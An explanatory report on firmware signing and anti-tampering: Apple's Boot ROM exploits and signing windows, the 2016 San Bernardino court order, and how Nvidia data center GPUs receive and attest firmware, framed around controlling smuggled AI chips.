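| 3GS chip | iPhone 3GS | June 19, 2009 | limera1n | 1.3 |
| A4 | iPad | April 3, 2010 | limera1n | 0.5 |
| A5 | iPad 2 | March 11, 2011 | checkm8 | 8.5 |
| A6 | iPhone 5 | September 21, 2012 | checkm8 | 7.0 |
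| A7 | iPhone 5s | September 20, 2013 | checkm8 | 6.0 |
| A8 | iPhone 6 | September 19, 2014 | checkm8 | 5.0 |
| A9 | iPhone 6s | September 25, 2015 | checkm8 | 4.0 |
| A10 | iPhone 7 | September 16, 2016 | checkm8 | 3.0 |
| A11 | iPhone 8 | September 22, 2017 | checkm8 | 2.0 |
| A12 | iPhone XS | September 21, 2018 | usbliter8 | 7.7 |
| A13 | iPhone 11 | September 20, 2019 | usbliter8 | 6.7 |

For the 3GS the count would be shorter still if it included the flaw that Apple knew about at launch.

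None of the eleven chips lasted ten years. The median is five years, but it means little because the eleven rows record only three discoveries. One bug, in code reused from chip to chip, accounts for seven of the chips. Anyone planning for hardware that must resist its owner for a decade should expect a single discovery to compromise several generations at once, with no way to repair any of them.

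Apple's record is much better if we count only exploits of its newest chip, which never had a public Boot ROM exploit from the arrival of the A5 in March 2011 through the release of usbliter8. When checkm8 came out, buyers could already get an A12 or A13 phone, and Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to do so. A customer worried about thieves can follow that advice, but it doesn't help a vendor keep enforcing a rule on old devices, because their owners don't want to replace them.

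All three exploits attacked the USB recovery mode. That mode has to accept outside data before it can check any of it, and it has to work when everything else on the phone is broken, so it can't rely on code that Apple can update. Apple could leave the recovery mode out of a future chip, which would give attackers much less code to exploit, but a phone with a damaged bootloader could then not be restored, at least by its owner.

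The gap between the release of the newest affected chip and the exploit has grown from 0.5 years to 2.0 and then 6.7. Apple's Boot ROMs may have become harder to break, or people who break them may have become less willing to say so, but three cases are too few to tell which. Belic (2026), in *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*, points to money as part of the reason public jailbreaks have become rare. Publishing a flaw leads Apple to fix it, while governments and brokers pay for flaws that stay secret. Apple can't fix the Boot ROM in devices it has already sold, but someone who publishes a Boot ROM flaw still gives up exclusive use of it and any chance that it will work on the next chip.

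Jailbreakers made that calculation as early as 2010. When limera1n came out, a second exploit for the A4, called SHAtter, already existed. A note posted on iClarified at the time argued that SHAtter should stay hidden until Apple fixed the flaw limera1n used, because releasing both would waste one, but in the end nobody used SHAtter.

checkm8 probably had private users as well. The telltale fix in iBoot was available for more than a year before the exploit came out, and axi0mX thought it likely that at least a couple of other researchers had exploited the bug after seeing it. Todesco's slides support this, since they credit two other researchers, littlelailo and Siguza, with their own way of triggering it. They also list a group from Cellebrite, which sells phone-cracking systems to police, among the people behind the checkra1n jailbreak. Belic considers it almost certain that Cellebrite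 and its competitor Magnet Forensics already had techniques similar to usbliter8. That is an outsider's guess, though a reasonable one.

Paradigm Shift sells offensive tools to governments and did not answer questions about why it published. Apple had by then been selling chips without the flaw for more than five years, so Paradigm Shift did not give up access to any future chips by publishing.

The times in the table are therefore upper limits:

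time to first exploit ≤ time to first public exploit

The A12 went 7.7 years without a public exploit, but someone could have broken it privately in its first month. Public exploits can show that a chip failed to last a decade, but there is no way to tell from the public record whether any chip lasted even a year. The same caution applies to the A14, which had no public exploit when usbliter8 came out. It went on sale in October 2020, so it was 5.7 years old by then, and the A12 and A13 had no public exploit at that age either.

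## How Apple closes signing windows

The owner of a phone with no usable Boot ROM exploit can install only firmware that Apple is signing that day. On September 21, 2026, Apple stopped signing iOS 26.6.2. iOS 27 had come out a week earlier, according to MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026), and people who had installed it could no longer return to iOS 26.

### What a closing changes

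Apple closes a signing window by changing its server. The company keeps a short list of versions it will sign and checks every installation against that list, whether the version is newer or older than the one on the phone, as Mendes explains in *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26* (2026). Once Apple removes a version from the list, the server refuses requests for it. Apple sends nothing to any phone, and the firmware files that people have saved don't change.

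A phone that already runs a version Apple has stopped signing keeps its ticket and starts as usual. The owner sees a notice that an update is available and can ignore it.

The closing matters to that owner only if damaged software forces a restore from a computer, which after September 21 meant moving to iOS 27. (Erasing a phone from its own settings menu is different, because that deletes the data but leaves the installed system in place, so it needs no approval.)

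Apple does not usually announce closings. Outsiders find them by querying the server, which anyone can do without owning the device. Aaron Perris, who posts such findings on X, spotted the September closing, and news sites then reported it. The reported date of a closing is therefore the date somebody noticed it, and the window may have closed some hours earlier.

### How long a window stays open

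Apple usually keeps signing a version for a while after releasing its replacement. *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release* (Hall, 2026) says that Apple stops once the newer version has proved generally free of major issues. The overlap lets people return to the previous version if an update is bad. In September 2014, for example, iOS 8.0.1 cut off cellular service and disabled the fingerprint reader on many new iPhone 6 models. Apple withdrew it the same day and told owners to reinstall iOS 8.0, which they could do because Apple was still signing it.

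The table below gives dates for ten versions. The closing date for iOS 18 comes from an owner's post on Apple's developer forum, *IOS downgrade from 26 to 18*. 3DMGame's *苹果停止老机型iOS签名验证 部分机型降级通道封死* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the five versions from iOS 6 to iOS 10. Apple was still signing those five on July 9, 2026, so the last column counts their days up to that date. Apple may have stopped and restarted signing some of them in between.

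| Version | Release | First replacement | Closing | Days from replacement to closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone OS 3.0 | June 17, 2009 | 3.0.1, July 31, 2009 | September 9, 2009 | 40 |
| iOS 6.1.3 (one iPad 2 model, over the air) | March 19, 2013 | iOS 7, September 18, 2013 | Still open | 4,677 so far |
| iOS 8.4.1 (two old iPads, over the air) | August 13, 2015 | iOS 9, September 16, 2015 | Still open | 3,949 so far |
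| iOS 9.3.5 (the same iPads) | August 25, 2016 | 9.3.6, July 22, 2019 | Still open | 2,544 so far |
| iOS 10.3.3 (iPhone 5c) | July 19, 2017 | None | Still open | |
| iOS 9.3.6 (the same iPads) | July 22, 2019 | None | Still open | |
| iOS 18.6.2 | August 20, 2025 | iOS 26, September 15, 2025 | September 23, 2025 | 8 |
| iOS 26.5.1 | First half of 2026 | 26.5.2, June 29, 2026 | By July 7, 2026 | At most 8 |
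| iOS 26.6.1 | August 17, 2026 | 26.6.2, September 8, 2026 | By September 21, 2026 | At most 13 |
| iOS 26.6.2 | September 8, 2026 | iOS 27, September 14, 2026 | September 21, 2026 | 7 |

On current phones the overlap now seems to last about a week. The size of the update made no visible difference. Owners had about a week to go back to the previous version after both iOS 26.5.2, a small security release, and iOS 27, a major version with far more in it that could go wrong. Apple has published no schedule, and these are only a few closings within twelve months, so a longer overlap next time would not be surprising.

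The whole window can be very short when releases come close together. AppleInsider's *iOS 26.6.2, iPadOS 26.6.2 land* (2026) correctly guessed that 26.6.2 would be the last version before iOS 27. It was the newest version for 6 days and Apple signed it for 7 more, so users had 13 days to get a ticket for it, compared with 84 days for iPhone OS 3.0.

The owner who wrote on Apple's forum complained that Apple had closed the signing window for iOS 18 "much earlier than Apple usually does." That may have been true in 2025, but a year later Apple closed the window for iOS 26 a day faster, so early closing now looks like the new practice.

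### Old devices and older branches

The gaps of several years in the table are all for devices that Apple no longer updates. For example, iOS 10.3.3 is the last version for the iPhone 5c. If Apple stopped signing it, an owner who had to restore a 5c couldn't install any version of iOS. Apple therefore keeps signing it, even though attackers have had nine years to study its flaws.

The list is therefore roughly the newest version that each device can run, whether or not that version is safe, plus some older ones. The iPad 2 with a modem for CDMA networks, the kind Verizon used, has a wider choice of versions than an iPhone 18. Its owner can get 9.3.5 as well as the newest version, 9.3.6, and can still get 6.1.3 and 8.4.1 over the air. Apple presumably keeps those last two so that an iPad on a very old system can update in steps.

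Apple also keeps fixing the previous major version for people who haven't upgraded. The iOS 26.6.1 update, for example, delivered fixes that had first appeared in the iOS 27 test versions (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1*, 2026). Apple had also released iOS 26.7 by the time it stopped signing 26.6.2, but 26.7 has no restore file (Levytam, *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27*, 2026). Phones on iOS 26 can receive it as an update, but a phone on iOS 27 can't go back to it through an ordinary restore because the computer has no package to install.

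A downgrade to iOS 26 may still have been possible. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) links to a report of a roundabout method, which is plausible because Apple's signing server still had to approve iOS 26.7 for phones updating to it.

### The July 2026 stoppage

On July 8, 2026, Perris noticed that Apple had stopped signing software for several old iPhones and iPads, including the iPhone 5c, the cellular version of the first iPad mini and the CDMA iPad 2. Gizchina's *Apple Just Fixed a Glitch That Bricked Legacy iPhones and iPads* (2026) also lists the CDMA iPhone 4. Only the approvals for modem firmware were missing, but restores failed without them.

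Mendes (2026) published *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads* that afternoon. Almost exactly 24 hours later, Mendes added a note that Apple was signing again.

Before signing resumed, journalists treated the stoppage as deliberate. The 9to5Mac article said that owners of old devices would no longer be able to restore them. Le Monde Informatique's article was titled *Apple tue le support de ses vieux iPhone et iPad* ("Apple kills support for its old iPhones and iPads"), and 3DMGame's title said that the way to downgrade was sealed. Once signing had resumed, Gizchina called the stoppage a glitch or an oversight. This is more likely, since most of the affected versions were the last ones for their devices and Apple had no obvious reason to withdraw them. Gizchina's statement that owners could not even factory reset these devices is probably overstated, because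 erasing a device from its settings menu doesn't involve Apple.

The journalists had no good way to tell whether Apple had removed a version on purpose or by accident, because the server refuses to sign it in either case and gives no reason. Apple could avoid some of this confusion by publishing its list of signed versions, with a date and a reason for each removal. An accidental removal would then stand out, because the server would refuse a version that was still on the published list.

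In January 2018, Apple's server briefly signed a number of versions that Apple had withdrawn, some of them years old, apparently by mistake. Such an error is harder to undo than a wrongful refusal like the one in July 2026, which does little lasting harm because owners can restore their devices once Apple corrects it. Tickets issued by mistake stay valid even after Apple stops signing the old versions, and a phone that installed one during those hours can go on running it for as long as the hardware lasts.

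### Macs let the owner decide

On a Mac with Apple's own processor, the owner can opt out of signing windows. Asahi Linux's *Introduction to Apple Silicon* describes three settings:

| Setting | What the owner can install | Contact with Apple at installation | How to select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Security | macOS versions that Apple currently signs | Required | Default |
| Reduced Security | Any macOS version that Apple has signed | Not required | In the recovery system, with an owner's password |
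| Permissive Security | Also kernels from other developers, such as Linux | Not required | In the recovery system, after holding down the power button, with an owner's password |

Apple can close a signing window for macOS under Full Security much as it does for an iPhone, but closing the window has no effect under Reduced Security. According to Asahi Linux, Apple leaves current and past versions of complete Mac system images on a public server.

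To lower the security setting, the owner has to start the recovery system, a small separate copy of macOS for repairs, and enter a password there. This stops a thief who has the Mac but not the password. Permissive Security also requires somebody to hold down the power button, which malware can't do even if it has learned the password. The Secure Enclave keeps the list of people who count as owners, beginning with whoever first set up the Mac.

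Each installed system also has its own setting. Someone can use the same Mac to run an everyday copy of macOS on Full Security and an old version on Reduced Security for testing. A flaw in the old version puts the data at risk while that version is running, but the everyday system keeps its own checks.

Old systems cause fewer compatibility problems on Macs than on iPhones. According to Asahi Linux, each installed version of macOS brings its own firmware for many of the Mac's smaller processors, so an old system can run with the firmware that Apple built for it. The first bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware are exceptions, because all the systems on a Mac share them. Apple also still has some control when a Mac is so badly damaged that another computer has to rewrite everything on it, because that kind of restore must contact Apple's server.

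Many iPads use the same M-series chips as Macs, but Apple doesn't offer their owners the setting. The strict rule on iPhones and iPads is therefore a product decision rather than a hardware limitation. Apple relaxes the rule on Macs because customers expect to run whatever software they like on them.

The Mac's solution doesn't help a system meant to restrain the owner, though, because it distinguishes the owner from everyone else and then lets the owner through. With smuggled AI chips, whoever has the password is the person the rule is meant to restrain.

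### The security case and the owners' case

Apple closes signing windows to prevent downgrade attacks, and the case for doing so has grown stronger. iOS 26.5.2 fixed 25 security issues, including some that Apple had planned to fix in iOS 26.6 but moved forward, citing the risk of hacking with AI. Attackers can also use each such release to find the flaws it fixed, much as the iBoot fix led axi0mX to checkm8. In the spring of 2026, the security company Calif repeatedly reverse-engineered Apple's updates and found fixes that Apple hadn't disclosed. In April it published an "autonomous" analysis of a kernel flaw that Apple had already fixed. An old version becomes dangerous within days of its replacement if a machine can work out the flaws from the fixes that quickly.

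But closing the signing window protects fewer people than the update's security fixes do. A phone still running the old version keeps its flaws. Closing the window helps only phones that have already updated, and only against someone who can reinstall their software, usually a person with the phone and a cable or an attacker who already controls the phone. A spy who sends a malicious link from another country can't downgrade the phone first. For most users, installing an update promptly therefore matters much more than whether Apple stops signing the old version after one week or four.

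Closing a signing window early can hurt people whose phones the new version has broken. ipsw.me's *iOS 26.0.1 (23A355) for iPhone 16 Pro* reproduces Apple's notes on the first repair release for iOS 26. After updating to iOS 26, a small number of users could not connect to a cellular network, and VoiceOver, the screen reader that blind people rely on, could stop working for some users. Apple released the repair on September 29, 2025, but it had stopped signing iOS 18 on September 23, so for six days those people could neither install a fix nor return to iOS 18.

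Something similar seems to have happened the following year. WinFuture reported crashes under iOS 27 and a serious bug in Face ID. Apple released iOS 27.0.1, which fixed the crashes, after it had stopped signing iOS 26. This fits poorly with the idea that Apple waits until the new version is free of major issues. Perhaps Apple judges a fault by how many phones it affects, so one that affects one user in ten thousand doesn't count as major, however bad it is for that user.

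Other complaints have nothing to do with faults. The owner on Apple's forum wrote that the new features of iOS 26 were hard to get used to and asked Apple to sign iOS 18.7. Security is a weaker reason to refuse that request than it may seem, because iOS 18.7 was a current security update for the old branch, released on the same day as iOS 26. Going back to 18.6.2 would have brought old flaws back, but 18.7 was a version Apple was still willing to give to others. The same applies to iOS 26.7 a year later. Apple can still argue that the newest version is safer, since older branches may not receive every fix. But it leaves millions of people on the older branch and keeps sending them updates, so it evidently considers the branch safe enough to use.

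The security case thus supports withdrawing particular flawed versions. It gives much less support for preventing owners from returning to the old major version after a week. That policy probably has more to do with Apple's wish to have everyone on the same system. Apple could address most of the owners' objections by providing a restore file for the latest update to the old branch. As a smaller concession, it could keep signing the old version until the first bug-fix release for the new one, which in 2025 would have extended the overlap from 8 days to 14.

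### Flaws in the version Apple still signs

Closing old windows does not protect against flaws in the newest version. On October 16, 2026, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris, on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, which was only a few weeks old. The jailbreak was untethered, and WinFuture describes it as the first of that kind on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. Calif posted videos the same day in *iPhone* (2026) and promised to release everything "in due time."

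An attack like this doesn't need a downgrade, a saved ticket or a repeated nonce. The phone has the version that Apple wants it to have, and the ticket that Apple issued for it was checked before the attack began. According to WinFuture, the attackers had to escape the restrictions on ordinary apps, take over the kernel and defeat hardware protections.

A week later, Calif also jailbroke Apple's new folding phone, the iPhone Duo, on iOS 27.1, only a few hours after the phone went on sale (Martin, *L’iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !*, 2026).

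On November 3, Calif posted a video of a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of spyware that turns off many features. According to Martin (2026), in *Le jailbreak de Calif contourne le mode isolement d'iOS 27*, the user accepts a PDF, supposedly a résumé, over AirDrop and opens it, and Calif's logo and an animated character appear in the phone's settings. Both are still there after the phone installs iOS 27.2 and restarts. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) also stressed that the jailbreak had survived the update.

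To install 27.2, the phone must have obtained a new ticket from Apple, whose server would have recorded an ordinary update of an ordinary phone. According to Stefan Esser, a member of the team, the flaw that lets the jailbreak persist is in a place the update doesn't touch (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*). Esser gave no further details. The ticket covers the system files, so the jailbreak presumably stays in data that the ticket doesn't cover and uses the flaw to regain control each time the phone starts.

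According to Calif, iOS 27.2 fixes most of the flaws behind the team's earlier jailbreak. Nobody outside the team knows whether the November attack would also work on a phone that already had 27.2 when the PDF arrived. As of November 12, Apple had not fixed the persistence flaw because Calif had not yet sent it the technical details. The team plans to report the flaws and doesn't plan to release a public jailbreak tool.

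Owners therefore can't use any of this yet, and the demonstrations are little evidence of how many others have found similar flaws. They suggest, though, that finding such flaws is getting easier. Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to take Apple's software apart and look for errors. According to Rechsteiner, the team also said in a talk that it had access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work and could use it to build, within a few hours, attacks that need at most one click from the victim.

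If Apple fixes the persistence flaw, closing the signing windows for the versions that have it will have its usual benefit, because owners who have updated won't be able to go back and use the flaw. But Apple has to know about the flaw to fix it. Calif showed its work on stage, whereas a company that sells exploits to governments would keep the flaw secret, and Apple would go on signing the flawed version.

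## Dependence on Apple's server and orders to sign

An iPhone needs Apple's signing server every time someone updates or restores it. A firewall that blocks the connection, or a fault at Apple, can therefore leave an owner with a phone that won't start. Anyone with power over Apple can also try to control what the server signs. The FBI tried this in 2016 with a court order for special firmware that would run on one particular phone.

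### Sites without a connection

A company that filters its internet traffic must let its Apple devices reach the servers they need to install, update or restore their software. Apple's *Use Apple products on enterprise networks* lists these servers. If a firewall can filter only by IP address, Apple tells administrators to allow connections to a block of about 16.8 million addresses that it owns. Some companies decrypt their staff's traffic to inspect it, but Apple's services drop connections that have been decrypted. The signing server accepts requests through a proxy, so a site can send them all through one machine that it monitors closely.

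Keeping a copy of each update on a nearby Mac saves bandwidth, but phones still have to request Apple's approval to install it. This setup also adds two connections to Apple, one for the Mac to register and one for phones to look up its location.

A site with no connection at all can still do a few things:

| Task | Possible without contacting Apple? |
|---|---|
| Start an iPhone that already works | Yes, with its stored ticket |
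| Update or restore an iPhone | No |
| Erase an iPhone from its settings menu | Yes, but not set it up again afterward |
| Install macOS under Reduced Security | Yes, according to Asahi Linux |

If such a site erases a phone, no one can finish setting it up again until the phone reaches Apple's activation servers.

In principle, someone could carry the signing request out of the building on a USB stick and bring the ticket back, though taking the phone outside is easier. With the USB stick, the phone would have to stay on and waiting until the ticket arrived, since a restart would give it a new nonce.

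An outage at Apple cuts off every site at once. The stoppage of July 2026, which affected several old models, lasted about a day. The damage from an outage depends on how often devices need approval:

devices affected ≈ number of devices × length of outage ÷ average time between approvals

Suppose an organization has 10,000 phones and each needs a restore once every two years on average. A one-day outage of Apple's signing server would then affect about 14 of them. If every phone had to renew its approval daily, the same outage would affect all 10,000. Apple's customers can put up with a day's failure largely because tickets don't expire.

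### The internal signing server

Apple's engineers have to install software that the public server won't sign, such as unfinished versions of iOS. According to the iPhone Wiki, they use SpiderCab, the internal server that also signs withdrawn versions. A community wiki is weak evidence for the details, but Apple must have some service of this kind.

Apple's public server has exposed a few details of the systems behind it. In late 2012 it briefly displayed a list of its services, and one status service returned a private address that was probably on Apple's internal network. By February 2020 Apple had closed that type of service to outsiders.

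A second, more permissive signer matters because a phone checks the signature and has no idea which server produced it. If phones on sale accept tickets from both servers, then

firmware a phone accepts = what the public server signs + what the internal server signs

In that case, an employee with access to SpiderCab, or an intruder on Apple's network, could still get an old and vulnerable version signed for a chosen phone after its signing window closed on the public server. In January 2018, the public server mistakenly signed withdrawn versions for anyone who requested them, which had much the same effect for a few hours.

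Apple could limit the danger by giving the internal server a certificate that works only on development hardware. Image4 certificates can require a property to have a particular value, and tickets already state whether they are for a production device. The wiki doesn't say whether Apple does this, or whether SpiderCab signs old versions for customers' phones. If it does, Apple has to protect SpiderCab at least as well as the public server, even though far fewer people use SpiderCab.

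### The San Bernardino order

In December 2015, Syed Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people at a holiday party in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c running iOS 9, and the consent of the county health department that owned it, but nobody had the passcode.

The phone used a four-digit passcode, so there were only 10,000 possibilities. The FBI engineer Stacey Perino estimated in *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government’s Reply* (2016) that a computer could try them all in less than a day. But each guess had to be typed by hand, and iOS imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and could erase the phone's data after ten. Moving the data to a faster computer wouldn't have helped, because the encryption key depended on both the passcode and the secret UID key in the phone's chip.

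The FBI had built its own tool for the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4. The tool used the Boot ROM flaw behind limera1n to load unsigned software that guessed passcodes. Apple had fixed that flaw in later chips, and Perino knew of no published jailbreak for an iPhone 5c that nobody had unlocked since it was switched on. The FBI therefore needed software with Apple's signature.

On February 16, 2016, the government asked for a court order, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day. The order required Apple to provide software that removed the delays and the automatic erasure and let a computer submit the guesses. Apple was to code the software "with a unique identifier of the phone" so that it would load only on Farook's. The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other decisions, in this case the search warrant.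 Apple asked the court to withdraw the order in a motion that began, "This is not a case about one isolated iPhone," as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016).

Under Supreme Court precedent, the judge had to consider how closely Apple was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and how necessary its help was. In its March 10 brief, the U.S. government (2016) argued that because iPhones run only software that Apple signs, Apple remained connected to every phone it had sold, and nobody else could do the job. Personalization thus helped make Apple a target for the order. If the 5c had run anyone's software, the FBI could have adapted its old tool without Apple's help.

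### One phone or thousands

The government answered fears about security mainly by pointing to the ECID. Perino explained that Apple's signature would tie the software to Farook's phone, as it does in any installation. Apple could also write the software to read the phone's ECID and shut down on the wrong phone. The software "disarms a booby trap affixed to one door," according to the government's brief. Apple could keep the software to itself, and it already guarded the iOS source code and its signing key, which were more dangerous.

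In a sworn statement, Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander disputed the description of how signing works. Apple filed the statement together with its lawyer's *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna in Support of Apple Inc.’s Reply* (2016). He said that only the signature is specific to one phone, so once the special software, which Apple called GovtOS, existed, fitting it to another phone of the same model would likely take "only minutes."

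Apple had estimated that creating the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, or 480 to 1,600 hours at 40 hours a week. If each additional phone then took ten minutes, a thousand more phones would add only 167 hours. Apple had objected partly because of the work involved. Since most of that work would go into the first phone, Apple would find each later order harder to resist on those grounds.

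Neuenschwander added that a malicious actor "with sufficient access" could also adapt the software to other phones. That access would have to include Apple's signing service. Apple (2016), in its reply of March 15, quoted security experts who compared such software to a skeleton key for a whole class of devices, but their warning was about a signed update "not truly limited to a single device." The government had the better argument about theft, because a thief with only the unsigned software could not run it on an iPhone with working signature checks, and a thief with the signed copy could run it only on Farook's phone.

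Apple had the better argument about how many phones would follow. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases, and the New York prosecutor Cyrus Vance had spoken of thousands of phones. Good Morning America reported that court records unsealed in February listed at least 15 federal requests to unlock iPhones within five months. The government replied that judges should decide each case on its own facts, and that Apple had already handled 27,000 law enforcement requests about devices in half a year. Apple could therefore cope with the paperwork, but the computer scientist Susan Landau, whose testimony Apple cited, had a different concern, which the government's reply doesn't address. She warned that routine use would make the tool too easy for a sophisticated enemy to get.

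Apple also warned that foreign governments could demand the same software. The U.S. government said any such pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad, and pointed out that Apple had given China data in response to 74 percent of China's requests about iPhones in the first half of 2015. Apple answered that none of those requests had required it to write software that weakened its own security. An American ruling would not have bound a foreign court, but if Apple had complied with one, it could no longer have told a foreign court that the software didn't exist.

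Device binding limits where each signed copy runs, but not how many copies a court, a government or an intruder can get the signer to produce.

| Event | If the signature fits every iPhone 5c | If the signature fits one ECID |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the signed software | It works on any 5c | It works only on Farook's phone |
| Someone steals the software without a signature | It works on no 5c with intact checks | It works on no 5c with intact checks |
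| Courts order help with 1,000 more phones | The first copy works on all of them | Apple has to sign 1,000 more copies |
| Someone obtains the signing key | They can sign for any 5c | They can sign for any 5c |

Binding does help when more orders come, because each phone requires another request that Apple can count and a judge can refuse. Without binding, police who had the first signed copy could use it on other phones without asking anyone.

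That benefit disappears if Apple loses control of the key. In a footnote, the government said that if Apple preferred, Apple could hand over its source code and its "private electronic signature" so that the FBI could write the software itself. The government cited a 2014 appeals ruling that upheld penalties against a company for failing to comply with an order that included turning over an encryption key. Apple read the footnote as a threat and called the security implications catastrophic. That description was accurate, since whoever holds the signing key can put any ECID in a ticket.

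A vendor could design the signing process to limit the number of signatures. For example, if phones had refused any firmware whose measurement was missing from a public list, Apple could not have signed GovtOS in secret. A vendor could also divide control of the key among several parties, as some proposals for AI chips do.

### How the case ended

Pym never had to decide between these arguments. On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. A week later, the government reported that it had accessed the data without Apple's help. On March 29, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California cited the government's status report in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

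The case therefore left open whether a court can make a vendor write and sign firmware that weakens its own product. A federal judge in New York had ruled against the government on February 29 in a case about another locked iPhone, but the government had asked for a review and told Pym that the ruling did not bind her.

Once the checkm8 exploit became public in September 2019, the FBI would not have needed Apple's signature for a phone like Farook's.

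### Refusing one chip

The server could also use the ECID to refuse a particular phone. Apple already uses a list of research iPhones to give certain chips extra approvals, and it could use a list to refuse certain phones in the same way. Sending a different ECID would not help the owner, because the ticket would be for another chip.

If Apple refused to sign firmware for a phone, the phone would keep working but could not install updates, so its known flaws would accumulate. If its software became damaged, the owner could not restore it. Apple has little need to refuse stolen phones, because Activation Lock already stops thieves from setting up an erased phone without the owner's account.

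It is unclear whether Apple has ever refused to sign firmware for a particular phone based on its ID number. Apple says the server checks measurements against the versions it permits, and mentions no check on individual chips. But the same description also omits the list of research iPhones, so it is only weak evidence that no such check exists.

The hobbyists who watch for closing signing windows would probably miss such a refusal, because they test whether Apple signs a version for a model and don't know most owners' ECIDs. The owner could check by requesting the same version for a second phone of the same model. If the server repeatedly approved the second phone and refused the first, and the requests were otherwise identical, Apple would probably be singling out that chip.

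A government could also try to order Apple to refuse to sign firmware for certain phones, such as those that belong to people under sanctions. Apple would have a harder time arguing that this order was a burden than it did in 2016, because it would have to add each phone's ID number to a list instead of writing a new operating system.

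## How AI accelerator firmware is authorized today

Apple can refuse to authorize firmware for a single phone because every installation needs a new signature for that phone. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train and run large AI models, does not require this. Its data center GPUs run only firmware signed by Nvidia, but the same signature works on every GPU of the same model. Each GPU also has its own secret key, which lets customers check what the chip is running.

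Reporting what a chip runs is different from controlling what it may run, although both use hashes, signatures and lists of good versions. An iPhone doesn't start without a valid ticket for its software, whereas a GPU can accurately report that its firmware is outdated and keep computing. The report has no effect unless somebody requests it, reads it and acts on it.

### One firmware update on an Nvidia server

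The DGX H100 is an Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists separate firmware packages for the motherboard tray and the GPU tray. An administrator downloads both and installs them with a tool called nvfwupd. Updating the GPU tray from version 1.1.3 takes about 12 minutes. Updating the motherboard tray from that version takes 34 minutes if its parts update in parallel and 92 if they update one after another.

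One of Nvidia's GPU firmware packages is called nvfw_HGX_DGXH100-H200x8_240603.1.0.fwpkg. The name includes the server models, the number of GPUs and apparently a date, June 3, 2024. The name has no serial number because every customer downloads the same file. Any signature inside must therefore be valid on every chip the package is for. Nvidia still works this way in 2026. Its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* covers all DGX H100 and H200 systems with a single release.

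Many customers buy Nvidia's GPUs inside other companies' servers and get firmware from those companies. Dell tells customers in its *PowerEdge* article on GPU firmware to find the right file by entering the GPU model. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, owners had H100s with VBIOS (startup firmware) version 96.00.30.00.01 but needed 96.00.68.00.00 or later to use a security feature. One got the latest version by contacting the vendor, and Nvidia apparently had no part in the installation.

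Some H100 boards also have a separate root-of-trust controller with its own firmware. Dell's *PowerEdge* article on a failed update of that controller attributes the failure to the server's own secure boot setting, which kept the installer from reaching the hardware directly. Dell's fix is to turn secure boot off, install the update and turn secure boot back on. Nvidia's guide for the newer B200 servers also has separate procedures for updating root-of-trust controllers.

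Compared with an iPhone restore, the update looks like this:

| | iPhone restore | DGX H100 update |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The same for every phone of the model | The same for every server of the model |
| Also needed from the vendor | A ticket for this phone | Nothing |
| What the vendor signs | The measurements, the ECID and a nonce | The firmware |
| Same files and signature on another unit | The ticket fails | They work |
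| Can the vendor refuse this installation? | Yes | No |

Anyone who has the firmware package can update an H100, including someone who smuggled the chip. Nvidia could stop selling to a customer or close their download account, but the customer could still use another customer's copy of the file.

### How a GPU reports its firmware

The H100 owners on the forum wanted to use Confidential Computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and programs from whoever operates the server. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs in someone else's data center may want proof that a GPU is genuine and is running the right firmware before sending it patient records. Nvidia provides this proof through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running.

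A forum user studying the H100 outlined the process in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

1. The customer's software generates a nonce.
2. The driver passes it to a small processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the driver and the VBIOS.
3. The software gets the GPU's certificate and follows the chain of certificates behind it, checking that none has been revoked.
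4. It uses the GPU's certificate to verify the signature on the report.
5. It compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for those versions.

The ingredients are much the same as in Apple's exchange, but the signer and the checker have changed places:

Apple's ticket = sign(Apple's key; ECID, phone's nonce, permitted measurements)

Nvidia's report = sign(GPU's key; customer's nonce, actual measurements)

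The change also takes the nonce out of the owner's control, because the customer generates it. Jailbreakers could replay old tickets because the phone generated the nonce, and they had the phone. A data center operator can't reuse a report from last month, when the GPU had better firmware, because it contains last month's nonce. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, attestation results include whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, and which driver and VBIOS versions the GPU reported.

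An operator who wants to cheat therefore has to attack the GPU itself. One way is to extract the secret key from one GPU, which would let the operator sign a false report for any nonce. Another is to exploit any flaw in the measurement code that would let modified firmware produce the measurements of a good version.

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services used in the check. One stores the reference measurements, which Nvidia calls "golden" measurements, in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. Another compares a GPU's evidence with the appropriate manifest and returns a signed result. The third reports whether a manifest's certificate is still valid. Customers who prefer to do the comparison on their own machines can use a local verifier.

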